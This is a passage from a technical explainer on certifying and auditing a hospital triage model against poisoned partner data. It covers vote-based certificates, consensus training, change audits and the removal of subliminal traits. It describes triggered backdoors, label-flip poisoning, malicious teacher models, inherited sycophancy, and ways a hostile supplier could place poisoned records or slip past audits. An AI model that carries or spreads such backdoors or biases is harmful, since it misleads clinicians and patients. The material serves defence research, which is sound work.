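Here a_peers and a_own are the two accuracies, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the hospital's model is right on 80% of its test notes and the partners' on 60%, the partners keep 75% of their weight. The rule reduces the influence of poor supervision but doesn't block it, and a backdoored teacher with normal accuracy keeps its full weight. When participants had only about 50 labelled examples each, training without the rule was about one percentage point more accurate, probably because chance errors in such small samples made the rule reduce the weight of useful supervision.

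Checking the supplied labels directly is more informative when they have right answers. If 2% of a partner's preference pairs have swapped marks, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. At 0.5%, the chance is 53%. Clinicians sometimes disagree with honest labels too, so one odd pair proves little, but several with the same unusual phrase would justify rejecting the batch. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) calculates before training how much damage each pair could do if its label were wrong, then removes the most influential pairs or reduces their weight. The hospital could instead have its clinicians review those pairs and keep the honest ones in training.

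## Can a receiver prove that a few bad contributions cannot change an answer?

When three teachers label the same note, two honest ones that agree can outvote a hostile third. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses this idea to build a certificate for whole training sets. The receiver splits its training material into non-overlapping parts, trains one model on each, and takes the answer that most models give. Each poisoned record is in only one part, so it can corrupt only one vote. The proof assumes that the attacker controls the vote of every model whose part contains a poisoned record, and the answer is certified if those votes could not change it. The certificate therefore holds whatever the poisoned records contain and however training responds to them.

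### From a lead in votes to a guarantee

Let V₁ be the number of votes for the winning answer and V₂ the number for the runner-up, and suppose the attacker controls k parts. In the worst case, k models switch from the winner to the runner-up. The answer stays the same if

V₁ − k > V₂ + k

so the lead has to satisfy

V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

The factor of 2 is there because each switched vote takes one vote from the winner and gives one to the runner-up. A lead of 2k is enough if a fixed rule settles ties in the winner's favour. Answers in third place or lower start further behind, so the attacker gains nothing by backing them.

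The receiver can apply this condition to the votes it sees, even if some come from poisoned parts. If the winning answer leads by five votes and at most two parts are poisoned, the same answer would have won with clean versions of those parts.

For the proof to hold, the part a record goes into must depend on that record alone. Otherwise, one inserted record could push all the others into new parts. Levine and Feizi assign records using a hash, a calculation that turns each record into a number. Training must also be repeatable, so they fix the order of the records and the random seed. In their method, an altered record counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, because its new version may land in a different part.

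### One part for each supplier

A hospital with several partners can train one model on each partner's material, so that k counts bad partners instead of bad records. Suppose 11 partners' models vote on a chest-pain note, and eight choose level 2 while three choose level 3. Level 2 leads by five votes, so two bad partners cannot have changed the answer. Three could have, because if three of the eight votes for level 2 should have been for level 3, level 3 would have won 6 to 5.

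| Partners | Vote | Lead | Bad partners tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 11 to 0 | 11 | 5 |
| 11 | 8 to 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 11 | 6 to 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 to 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 to 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 to 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 to 1 | 1 | 0 |

Small networks need near-unanimity, and with two partners there is no guarantee at all.

The same count works for adapters, which a proof about the receiver's own training does not cover. The hospital can run its base model once with each partner's adapter and count each answer as one vote. A hostile partner then controls only one vote, however it made its adapter. Merging the adapters into one removes this protection, because a single bad adapter can then affect every answer.

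With a random split, as in the original method, even a small supplier can have records in most of the parts. Suppose 50,000 records are split into 500 parts of 100, and one supplier contributed 1% of the records. The chance that a given part contains none of its records is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The supplier therefore has records in about 63% of the parts, and because this is more than half, even a unanimous vote cannot guarantee that the supplier didn't change the answer. A supplier that knows the hash used to assign records to parts could affect as many parts as it needs with about 250 records, by placing each in a different part. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) recommends keeping each source's data in its own sandbox instead of a common pool.

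### Certificates that count participants

Federated learning researchers had already proved guarantees that count bad participants. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021) trains many models, each on a random subset of the participants, and combines their predictions by vote. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) added a version that divides the participants into separate groups. Its certificate is the vote-margin condition, counted in participants.

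In one test, Cao and colleagues divided images of handwritten digits among 1,000 simulated participants in 500 groups. With 100 malicious participants, the vote was provably right on 81% of the test images. With just one malicious participant, a single model made by averaging everyone's updates had no provably right answers. Merging rules that discount outliers do not fix this, because they limit how far the weights move but do not guarantee any particular label.

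Handwritten digits are an easy task, and 1,000 participants are far more than a hospital network has. Cao and colleagues also tested phone sensor data from 30 people, which is closer to a hospital network in size. With 500 randomly chosen pairs, they could still certify some answers when 8 of the 30 were malicious.

Overlapping groups give each model more data but let each bad partner affect more models. For example, eleven partners form 55 pairs, and 19 of them include at least one of two bad partners. The winning answer must therefore lead by more than 38 votes, as in a vote of 47 to 8. Even a unanimous vote is secure against only three bad partners, compared with five when each partner has its own model. With a few dozen organisations and small groups, the network can train a model for every possible group and calculate the certificate exactly. Larger networks have to sample groups, so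 the guarantee holds only with high probability.

Partners that will not share anything they have trained can instead answer queries with their own models. *Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) analyses a server that averages the partners' probabilities after discarding the most extreme values. The paper shows that this average can be very close to the honest partners' average and still favour a different answer when the top two are nearly tied. For 11 partners with two corrupted, its bound guarantees the answer only if the top two answers' probabilities are about 4.2σ apart, where σ measures how much the honest models disagree. If σ is 0.1, the required gap is 42 percentage points. The hospital can always count votes, but it cannot calculate this gap from the answers it receives because some of them may be corrupt.

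### Triggers, base models and shared sources

The certificate applies to each note as it arrives, so it also covers notes with an unknown trigger. Wang and Feizi (2023) state in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that this protection holds only if the trigger does not work on models trained without poisoned data. A strange reference code meets this condition because those models have learned nothing about it. A false sentence about the patient's symptoms might mislead all 11 models, in which case the vote would not help.

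This is probably why Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors as an open problem, although their certificate also holds for prompts that contain a trigger. The certificate compares a clean and a poisoned model on the same prompt, so it covers the effect of poisoning on the answer but not the effect of the trigger on models trained without poisoned data.

A 6 to 5 vote carries no guarantee, because a single bad partner may have decided it. The hospital can see the close vote immediately and send the note to a nurse or to the incumbent model. A hostile partner could make close votes common by always voting against the majority, which would take up staff time without changing any certified answer.

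The partners' models also share a base model. If the base has a backdoor, all 11 votes can change together, and the wrong answer will have the largest possible certified radius. Poisoned data from a common source has a similar effect. If six partners trained on the same tampered public notes, their models hold a majority of the votes even though all six partners are honest. The hospital can merge partners with a known common source into one part. If 4 of the 11 generated their notes with the same model, 8 parts remain. But merging partners and detecting a company that has joined under several names both require reliable provenance.

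### The price of small parts

Every model in the vote learns from only a fraction of the data. Levine and Feizi measured how much this reduces performance on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. The last column shows results for a variant in which the attacker can change only labels.

| Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Vote when only labels are at risk |
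|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 90.9% |
| 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 90.3% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | 89.0% |

The vote is more accurate than the individual models, but it cannot make up for training each one on only 50 images. Splitting the data into smaller parts can also weaken the guarantee. With 50 parts, inserting or removing nine records provably could not change the predictions for at least half of the test images, but with 250 parts the number of records fell to five because the models disagreed more.

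The label-only variant does much better because each model learns general features from all the images and needs its own part only for the labels. With 250 parts, changing 124 labels could not alter the predictions for half of the test images. A hospital that owns its notes and asks partners only for urgency levels can use the same approach, letting every model learn from all the notes but from only one partner's labels. It can also add its own labelled notes to every part, since no supplier controls them. A pretrained language model has a similar advantage, because it has already learned a good deal before it is trained on any of the partners' records.

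Running many models takes more time, though sometimes less than expected. Wang and Feizi made each model narrower as the number of parts grew. Training 16 of these models on 1.28 million small images took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-sized model. Classifying 50,000 images took 119 seconds instead of 15. Adapters would save memory because the hospital needs only one copy of the base model, but it would still have to run that model once for each partner.

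Voting can also discard the knowledge the hospital wanted from its partners. If only the children's hospital knows how urgent a certain fever is in infants, the other ten models may outvote its model. The vote count would look the same if ten honest partners had outvoted an attacker. The receiving hospital could restrict the vote on infants to partners with enough young patients, but a vote with fewer partners can tolerate fewer bad ones.

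### When the answer is a sentence

An urgency level is a single choice, so the vote-margin condition applies directly. A written answer is a sequence of tokens, each of which depends on the ones before it. Suppose the models vote on the fifth token of a treatment recommendation and the winner has a large lead. The votes were counted with the first four tokens fixed. If an attacker can change the second token, the models may vote differently on every token after it.

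Ghitu and Wicker treat stability and validity separately. Stability rules out any change to the output. To prove it, they use the vote-margin condition to find how many corrupted records each token can withstand, then take the smallest of these numbers. If none of the first ten tokens can change, the beginning of the answer is fixed, and the count for each later token among those ten remains valid. They introduce Targeted Partition Aggregation to prove validity, which rules out a specified harmful output. The receiver gives the models the start of the harmful phrase and calculates how many votes the attacker would need to make the phrase's next token win.

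Even for one token, forcing a particular answer can take many more bad parts than just changing the answer. Suppose 20 models vote on a triage note, with 10 for level 2, 7 for level 3, 2 for level 4 and 1 for level 5. Level 2 leads by three votes, so the answer is stable against only one bad part. With two, an attacker could make level 3 win by 9 to 8. To make level 5 win, the attacker would first move three votes to it from level 2, leaving levels 2 and 3 with seven each and level 5 with four. Moving three more from the two leaders would give level 5 seven votes, with six for one leader and five for the other. That takes six bad parts in total, so the hospital is safe from the dangerous level 5 answer if at most five parts are bad.

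The paper's printed formula for this calculation overstates how many votes an attacker must switch, because it includes the votes the target answer had before the attack. For a vote of 300 to 200 among 500 models, the formula gives a radius of 250, but 51 switched votes are enough to change the answer. If the experiments used the formula as printed, some of the validity results are too high. The stability results rely on the older vote-margin condition and do not have this problem.

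In the largest validity test, 500 small models voted on which software tool to call. The reported median radius of 249 is almost the maximum for 500 votes. The ensemble chose the right tool in 67% of cases, compared with 40% for the model before training. Ghitu and Wicker do not report the accuracy of one model trained on all 50,000 examples, so the accuracy lost by splitting the data is unknown. The certificate shows only that the attacker cannot change the ensemble's answer, so it also holds for wrong answers.

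Running the 500 models in sequence on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running them in parallel would remove most of the delay but require far more hardware. Training only the last three layers made answers about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median radius to 163.

### Guarantees after preference training

Ghitu and Wicker also divided a public collection of preference pairs into 20 parts and trained three models on them with DPO. The table gives the share of prompts on which corrupted pairs provably could not change the first token. In the run-off method, from *Run-Off Election* (2023), all the models vote a second time between the two leading answers, which usually widens the lead.

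| Model | Method | 1 corrupted pair | 5 corrupted pairs | 9 corrupted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Simple vote | 95% | 70% | 46% |
| OLMo-1B | Run-off | 100% | 96% | 62% |
| Gemma2-2B | Simple vote | 86% | 45% | 10% |
| Gemma2-2B | Run-off | 100% | 91% | 42% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Simple vote | 92% | 67% | 23% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | Run-off | 100% | 95% | 54% |

With five corrupted pairs, these guarantees covered only the first one to two tokens of an answer on average under the simple vote, and the first three to five under the run-off. The validity guarantee covered more tokens. To test it, the researchers gave the models the opening of a particular harmful answer and checked whether an attacker could force the next token. The reported guarantee covered an average of 20 to 25 tokens with one corrupted pair and 8 to 9 with nine. But it applies only to the exact wording of that answer, so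 a poisoned model might still give the same bad advice in other words.

If each of the 20 parts came from a different supplier, the columns would count bad suppliers instead of bad pairs. Data from separate organisations would probably vary more than the parts of a single collection do, so the models trained on it would agree less often and the percentages would be lower.

The vote also reduced the success rate of an actual attack in all 24 comparisons. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned about 10% of the preference data so that a short question at the end of a prompt made the model mention a chosen company, politician or topic. In the worst case for a single model, the vote reduced the attack success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%. In another case, the rate fell from 40.5% to 2.9%.

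None of this drop is certified, because poison in 10% of the data can reach all 20 parts. The drop may have occurred because each model saw only about a twentieth of the poisoned pairs. Souly and colleagues found that the success of a triggered backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples. Each model also trained for 250 steps instead of 5,000, which may have been too few to learn the backdoor. A receiver that trained each model for longer might see a smaller drop.

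### Agreement without a permanent vote

*Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate teacher model on each supplier's data, then combines the teachers' predictions to generate new answers. In the simplest version, each possible next token gets the lowest probability that any teacher gives it, and the method rescales the results to add up to 1. If one teacher gives a dangerous word a probability of 90% and another gives it 0.1%, the method uses 0.1% before rescaling. It then trains a fresh copy of the base model on these answers, and only this copy is used after training.

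In one experiment, four teachers learned to classify users' requests, and up to three of them also learned to give bad medical advice. Narang and colleagues used a version that changes the base model's probability for a token only if all the teachers move it in the same direction. The final model gave bad advice in 2.5–5% of its answers to medical questions, even with three bad teachers. It classified 86–88% of requests correctly, compared with 66% for the base model.

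Requiring unanimity removes any skill that even one supplier did not teach. In another test, three of four teachers had learned to end each answer with a joke, and the unanimous rule produced no jokes in 128 answers. A rule that needed only three teachers to agree produced 104. But when Narang and colleagues used the three-teacher rule in the medical experiment, the number of bad answers out of 80 rose from 1 with one bad teacher to 13 with two and 36 with three. The receiver has to set the threshold above the number of bad suppliers it expects and no higher than the number of suppliers that teach the skill.

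These measurements are not certificates, and Narang and colleagues did not test suppliers that know the rule and adapt to it. Training a single model on the answers of a certified vote would not generally preserve the certificate. An attacker who can change even one of those answers changes the new model's training data, and the certificate does not cover what the model learns from that data.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proves a limit on the probability that a whole written answer is unsafe. The method draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and tends to reject it if the other models assign it a much lower probability. After R failed attempts, it gives no answer. The probability of an unsafe answer is at most R times the average for the safest s models, where s is the number of models the receiver assumes to be safe. Suppose a hospital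 assumes that three of its five models are safe, and each of those three gives dangerous advice once in 100,000 answers to a certain prompt. With R = 10, the risk is at most 1 in 10,000. To exceed this limit, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in at least three models.

The limit doesn't require a definition of "unsafe", but the method works only if honest models often give similar answers. If Z is the overlap between their probabilities, the chance of no answer is (1 − Z)ᴿ. With R = 10, this is about 3% for an overlap of 30% and about 90% for an overlap of 1%. The overlap is usually very small for long answers. When Narang and colleagues tried the method on teachers that each began their answers with a different word, it answered none of the requests. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) also describes the method as too fragile for deployment and proposes a variant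 with its own risk limit.

### Other ways to certify training

Rose and Oprea average the predictions of models trained on random samples of the data with random noise added. This can certify predictions against an attacker who makes small changes to the training records and also adds a small trigger to inputs during use, which partition and vote does not cover. But the method applies to classifiers, and a guarantee that covers only small changes helps little against a supplier that can write its records from scratch. *Abstract Gradient Training* calculates how far poisoned data could move one model during training, which requires no vote, and suggests combining this calculation with voting. Differential privacy can also bound the effect of poisoned data, and voting can protect answers based on retrieved documents.

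Improvements to partition and vote may be limited. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets larger certified radii by using each record in several overlapping parts. But if the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, partition and vote is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence when it uses the most data-efficient learning method. A hospital network that wants to tolerate many more bad contributions would then need models that learn the task from fewer notes.

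## Can an update be confined to the behaviour it was meant to change?

Voting works when several partners teach the same task. If only the children's hospital has enough notes about young patients, the receiving hospital has to rely on that hospital alone for the update. It can then try to make the update change the model's answers about children without changing its answers about adults.

### Declaring the change in advance

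Usama and Qadir's audit compares the old and new models' decisions on the operator's own traffic. It starts with a "declared change envelope". Before training, the developer describes the update's scope, such as "patients under 16", and publishes a hash of the description, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the text. Otherwise, the developer could wait until the update was finished and define the scope to fit whatever had changed. The developer also has to state what share of traffic the scope covers, because a scope that covers all inputs would make any update look contained.

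Let m be that share, a the share of in-scope decisions that change, and λ the out-of-scope change rate. The share of all changed decisions that fall within the scope is then

ma / (ma + (1 − m)λ)

One of the adapters was trained on 2,000 medical questions. Medical questions made up 18.4% of the test traffic, and the adapter changed 22.1% of the decisions on them and 9.9% of the decisions on other questions. Changed decisions on medical questions were therefore 4.1% of all decisions, and changed decisions on other questions were 8.1%, so only about a third of the changes were on medical questions.

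As with the news update described earlier, a 2% cap on total change would have blocked this update because of its intended changes, which came to 4.1% of all decisions. A 5% cap would allow them, but it would also allow an update that changed none of the medical answers and 6% of the others.

Regulators already accept some changes if they are declared in advance. Usama and Qadir point to the EU's AI Act, which requires no new assessment for changes that the first assessment covered, and to the US Food and Drug Administration, which lets medical device makers specify future modifications beforehand.

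### A test that allows constant checking

After training, the hospital runs both models on notes outside the scope and keeps a running score R, which starts at 1. After each note, it multiplies R by

q/ε if the decision changed, or (1 − q)/(1 − ε) if it did not

Here ε is the highest acceptable change rate and q is a lower rate that the hospital hopes the update achieves. With ε = 5% and q = 1%, each unchanged decision multiplies R by 1.042 and each changed one multiplies it by 0.2. The update passes when R reaches 20, which takes 73 notes if no decisions change. Each changed decision adds about 39 more notes.

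If the true rate is exactly ε, the average multiplier is q + (1 − q) = 1, and at higher rates it is below 1. A score that does not grow on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so the hospital can check the score after every note without raising the risk of a false pass above 5%. Usama and Qadir average the score over ten values of q because nobody knows the true rate beforehand. If the hospital audits several versions of an update on the same notes and keeps the best, it must raise the threshold, since each version is another chance to pass by luck.

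### Where the changes landed

Usama and Qadir tested updates on 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven subject areas, using models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. On the two main models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, only about 7–36% of the decisions changed by the adapters for medicine, law and the news rule were within the declared scope. These figures are low partly because most of the questions were out of scope. If the medical adapter had changed decisions at random, 18.4% of the changes would have been medical.

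Measuring accuracy did not reveal the side effects. Outside medicine, the Qwen medical adapter raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, while 7.7% of decisions switched between right and wrong. Ten fine-tuned models published by other developers changed 6–14% of decisions, including one adapted for Russian that changed 14.1% of decisions on English questions.

The news rule, which was meant to move science and technology articles to the business category, had the widest side effects. The model had partly learned to prefer the letter C, because business was always option C in the training data and science always option D. Of the out-of-scope changes, 82–84% went to C. Shuffling the options lowered the out-of-scope change rate from 21.8% to 7.9% on Qwen and from 30.5% to 11.4% on Llama. In the same way, a triage adapter trained mostly on children at level 3 might learn to prefer level 3 for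 everybody.

The description of an update's scope barely helped predict which other decisions would change. For the medical and legal adapters, the incumbent's confidence predicted changes much better. These adapters changed 50–60% of the decisions on which the incumbent had been nearly tied, and fewer than 1% of its most confident ones.

### What the side effects follow

The out-of-scope change rate closely followed the KL divergence between the updated model and the incumbent on out-of-scope questions. The rank correlation was 0.94 across 256 variants, which covered several kinds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A correlation of 1 would mean that both measures put the variants in the same order.

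Part of this relation is a mathematical necessity. Let g be the gap between the incumbent's probabilities for its first and second choices. For another answer to win, the first choice's loss and the winner's gain must add up to at least g. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that links shifts in probability to KL divergence, then gives

KL ≥ g²/2

If the incumbent assigns 70% probability to level 2 and 25% to level 3, the gap is 0.45, and the level can change only if the KL divergence on that note is at least 0.10. If the probabilities are 51% and 49%, a divergence of 0.0002 is enough.

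The hospital can decide whether an update is worth auditing by counting how many of its own unlabelled notes meet this condition, meaning that the KL divergence is large enough for the decision to change. For 99 of the 256 variants, fewer than 10% of a separate set of questions met the condition, and 93 of those 99 changed fewer than 5% of out-of-scope decisions in the audit.

### Scaling, replay and anchoring

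A receiver can scale an adapter down, so that the layer multiplies by W + sBA with s below 1. If it does the training itself, it can also mix in old questions with the incumbent's answers, which is called replay, or penalise KL divergence from the incumbent on the training prompts. Anchoring puts the penalty on other prompts instead:

L = L_task + β × average KL(incumbent ‖ updated model) on the anchor prompts

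The anchor prompts need no labels, because the target is the incumbent's probabilities for the answer. The table shows results for Qwen. The medical gain is in percentage points of accuracy, and the news gain is the rise in the share of science and technology articles filed under business.

| Remedy | Medical gain | Medical: out-of-scope changes | News gain | News: out-of-scope changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
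| None | 2.2 | 9.9% | 82.7 | 21.8% |
| Adapter at half strength | 3.2 | 7.0% | 79.9 | 8.1% |
| Adapter at quarter strength | 2.5 | 4.8% | 35.8 | 4.4% |
| Replay of 1,000 questions | 2.3 | 6.5% | 83.9 | 6.6% |
| KL on training prompts, weight 1 | 2.1 | 5.3% | 80.3 | 4.5% |
| KL on training prompts, weight 10 | 1.1 | 2.2% | 2.4 | 1.4% |
| Anchoring, β = 1 | 2.2 | 3.3% | 84.3 | 1.6% |
| Anchoring, β = 10 | 2.0 | 1.4% | 82.3 | 1.1% |

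Scaling needs no training, so the hospital could apply it to the children's adapter on the day it arrives. Scaling to half strength kept nearly all of the news rule and removed almost two thirds of its side effects, while scaling to quarter strength lost more than half of the rule and still changed 4.4% of other decisions. The penalty on training prompts limits change on the prompts where the model is supposed to change, and at weight 10 it almost completely cancelled the news rule.

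Anchoring was the only remedy in the table that kept the news rule and held its side effects below 2%. The comparison with replay is not quite even, because replay used 1,000 old questions while anchoring drew 16 at each of 250 training steps. Part of the improvement came from removing the preference for the letter C, so the test with shuffled options is a fairer measure of anchoring's effect. In that test, anchoring cut out-of-scope changes from 7.9% to 1.8%.

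The format of the anchor prompts mattered more than their subject. Multiple-choice questions from unrelated collections worked nearly as well as questions from the test traffic, but general chat text hardly helped. So although the children's hospital cannot see the receiving hospital's records when it trains the adapter, it could probably anchor on public or artificial notes that ask for an urgency level in the usual form, provided it has a copy of the incumbent model.

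Anchoring reduced the smaller gain, on medical questions, for Qwen. On a larger set of 6,277 medical questions, the ordinary Qwen adapter gained 2.8 points and the anchored versions gained 1.5 to 2.2. On questions from a US medical licensing exam, the gain fell from 3.1–3.8 points to 1.2–2.6. Llama's medical gain was already small, and anchoring did not reduce it. Anchoring also removes accidental improvements outside the scope, because it holds the model to the incumbent's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

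Anchoring did not work in every case. On Mistral-7B, anchored adapters still changed about 10% of out-of-scope decisions at the usual learning rate. Full fine-tuning needed a very small learning rate, and with 64 anchor prompts per step a run took 21–23 minutes, compared with less than three without anchoring.

### What a 5% certificate covers

None of the ordinary adapters could pass the audit at a limit of 5%. Anchored adapters for medicine, law and the news rule passed on both main models after 200 to 1,750 unlabelled out-of-scope questions. An emergency department with 60,000 patients a year would collect 1,750 notes in less than two weeks. The result held on new questions, with retrained adapters, and when the researchers compared the models' written answers, although some updates needed up to 2,580 questions in that last comparison.

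A 5% limit is loose for triage, since it allows 250 changed decisions in 5,000 adult notes. Only the news rule on Qwen passed a 2% limit, and that took 2,325 questions. Limits much below 1% cannot be met while numerical noise alone changes 0.4–1.2% of decisions.

An update can also change few decisions on average but nearly all of them in one group of inputs. One anchored update, meant to replace 400 facts, changed 5.3% of out-of-scope decisions on Qwen, but it changed 89% of decisions on questions about similar facts, which made up 3.6% of the traffic. If strokes account for 2% of adult notes, an update could change every stroke decision and still pass a 5% limit. So the hospital has to list the groups that matter before training and audit each one separately, which takes much longer for rare conditions.

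No update passed for open-ended chat, even at a limit of 10%. Usama and Qadir had the models answer 2,000 chat prompts, and a larger model judged whether the content of the answers had changed. Even without an update, grouping the inputs differently changed the content of 21.4% of Qwen's answers and 11.4% of Llama's, because a tiny numerical difference early in an answer can change everything after it. Ordinary updates changed 40–51% of answers and anchored ones 23–40%. Anchoring helped, but no test can confirm a 5% limit when regrouping the inputs alone changes more than twice that share of answers. The researchers did not check the larger model's judgements against those of human readers.

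### When the supplier is hostile

The largest gap is that Usama and Qadir tested ordinary updates, without a backdoor or a supplier trying to pass the audit, so the following points about hostile suppliers are inference. Anchor prompts will rarely contain an attacker's trigger, so the penalty has no effect on what the model does when the trigger appears. As calculated earlier, an audit of a few thousand notes will usually miss a trigger that occurs once in 100,000. Anchoring could even help a dishonest supplier by removing accidental side effects that might have led the hospital to reject the adapter.

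Anchoring may work better against a broad bias. If a partner's notes teach the model to underrate pain in general, many of its ordinary decisions will shift, and an anchor penalty in the hospital's own training would resist that shift.

### Using the adapter only where it belongs

The hospital can instead load the adapter only for notes within the declared scope (patients under 16 in the earlier example) and leave the rest to the incumbent. This also works for written advice, where the audit fails. A program called a router decides which model answers each note. The out-of-scope change rate cannot exceed the share of out-of-scope notes that the router sends to the adapter by mistake. If it misdirects 2% of adult notes, the adapter can change at most 2% of adult decisions.

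The router is the weak point because this limit holds only for ordinary traffic. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), which is about choosing between cheap and expensive models, warns that a learned router gives attackers a new target. They can look for wordings it misjudges. If the operator retrains the router on results from daily use, an attacker who can submit many requests may also be able to bias later versions. In triage, one misleading phrase could send every adult's note containing it to the adapter. Routing by registered age avoids this, but many scopes, such as "chest pain", have no recorded field to route by.

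Routers built for performance can also make it harder to confine each adapter's influence. In *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026), a router selected from 1,567 public adapters for one Llama model by comparing tasks. Combining adapters from related tasks sometimes beat the adapter trained for the task itself. A hospital that combined adapters from three partners would let all three influence a single answer.

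### Finding a hidden trait without knowing its name

Anchoring and routing mainly protect the model's behaviour on notes outside the update's scope. On notes within the scope, the hospital wants the model to change, and the data that teach a skill may also carry a hidden trait. Most methods for blocking such a trait require the receiver to know what it is.

STIFLE does not, but it needs several datasets from the same teacher. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, start from the idea that a teacher passes on its trait in everything it writes, while the skills in its datasets vary. The receiver trains a fresh copy of the same base model on each dataset and records how the weights change. It then calculates the average change Δ̄ and a matrix S that describes how the changes differ between datasets. The estimated direction of the trait is

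û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

Suppose that three datasets move the model by 1.05, 1.05 and 0.9 along the trait's direction, and by 2, 6 and 4 along the direction of a medical skill. The average changes are 1 for the trait and 4 for the skill, so the average update lies mostly along the skill's direction. The variances are 0.005 and 2.67, so dividing each average by its variance gives 200 for the trait and 1.5 for the skill. Egan and colleagues prove that û points almost entirely along the trait if the trait is much more consistent across datasets than any shared skill, the trait's strength is unrelated to the skills, and the remaining changes average out.

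The receiver can then remove the trait from an update Δ by using

Δ − α(Δ · û)û

with α between 0 and 1. A much larger α reverses the trait's component and magnifies it, which can show the receiver what it has found. With α between about 5 and 8, models mentioned the hidden animal even when asked something unrelated, such as the capital of France.

The tests covered nine animal preferences and ten tasks on one model with 7 billion parameters. For each task, the researchers calculated the direction from the other nine adapters. A suitable α removed the preference with almost no loss of task performance, although they did not measure performance on writing code. When α rose above 1, the preference returned and performance fell sharply.

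Egan and colleagues did not test backdoors or other conditional traits. They argue that a trait that varies a lot between datasets is less dangerous because the student will not acquire it reliably. This does little to reassure a hospital that wants only one dataset. If the regional group's chest-pain notes carry a bias that its other notes lack, the other datasets will not reveal it. The method also always produces a direction, even when there is no trait, so someone has to check what that direction does.

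### Watching a trait the receiver can name

A receiver that can name the trait can limit it during training. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, write instructions that would produce the trait, along with neutral ones, and find a weighted set of test answers whose probabilities distinguish between the two. During training they calculate

δ = w · (ℓ_now − ℓ_start)

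where ℓ lists the log-probabilities of the test answers and w holds their weights. Training proceeds normally while δ stays within a narrow corridor around zero. Outside it, a penalty grows with the square of the distance from the corridor.

On Qwen2.5-7B, students trained on number lists from a malicious teacher gave malicious answers 29.5% of the time. The corridor reduced this to 6.4%, compared with 0% before training. It also reduced a preference for owls from 30.7% to 1.7%, close to the original model's 1.1%. Accuracy on the number task fell by at most 0.14 percentage points. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell by 3.5 to 4.3 points in the animal tests, although only the owl preference had passed to the student appreciably without the corridor. A general KL penalty strong enough to match the corridor's malicious-answer rate on Qwen lowered accuracy by about 12 points, probably because it also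 limits the changes that training is meant to make.

The hospital would need a separate set of test answers for each trait it wants to prevent. Liu and colleagues leave open what happens when traits are unknown, training is longer, or a supplier adapts to the corridor.

### Removing the direction that carries a trait

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that a subliminal preference mostly consists of one direction added to the model's internal activity. When they reset the student's activity along this direction to the original model's value, more than half of the trait's effect disappeared. When they removed the teacher's version of the direction while the teacher was writing the data, almost none of the trait reached the student.

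Only the supplier can make the second correction, and it has to know what the trait is. The receiver can find a direction without knowing the trait, by comparing its model before and after training. But the researchers used the layer where the correction worked best, and a receiver can't identify that layer without measuring the trait. When a model trains on useful notes, the comparison would also pick up some of the wanted skill, so resetting that direction could undo part of the update.

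The training method may offer another defence. In tests by Blank and colleagues, preferences passed to students trained with low-rank adapters, but not to those that were fully fine-tuned or trained with plain gradient descent. A hospital might therefore choose full fine-tuning, but this can worsen ordinary side effects. At the highest learning rate Usama and Qadir tried, full fine-tuning on the news rule changed 38.3% of out-of-scope decisions on Qwen and 71.0% on Llama, far more than the adapters did.

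For a preference tied to a single known word, a small edit to the model is enough. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, trained students on a teacher's probabilities but left the teacher's favourite word out of the training loss. One student's probability of using the word still rose from 0.007% to about 50%. The preference had passed through related words, such as "eight" and "nine" for "seven", because the model's output matrix represents them in similar ways. Madl removed this overlap from the word's row w in the output matrix:

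w′ = w − UUᵀw

where the columns of U span the directions of the related words. The word's probability then fell below 0.1%, and the model's ability to predict ordinary text did not change. The edit worked equally well on a model with 6.9 billion parameters. A receiver that does not know the word can use Madl's software to look for words that have become unusually likely since training.

This approach fails for behaviour that depends on the situation. Madl also tested sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong. Students acquired about 63% of the teacher's effect, although the training loss left out the words that mark agreement or correction. The habit was mainly in the model's inner layers rather than its output matrix, and four kinds of audit missed it in two model families. Madl describes removing such behaviour as an open problem. A triage model that overuses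 level 4 only for patients with chest pain would probably be such a case, because the fault lies in how the model connects a symptom to a level, and no single word need become more likely overall.

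## What happens when contributions accumulate over parties and rounds?

Suppose the hospital checks the children's adapter in March and a second adapter in June, and approves both. From June on it runs a model with both adapters, a combination that neither check covered. When partners train a model together, they exchange updates over many rounds, and a change too small to notice in one round can grow.

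### Two harmless adapters, one harmful model

A receiver can merge adapters for the same base model by adding their updates, so that a layer multiplies by

W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

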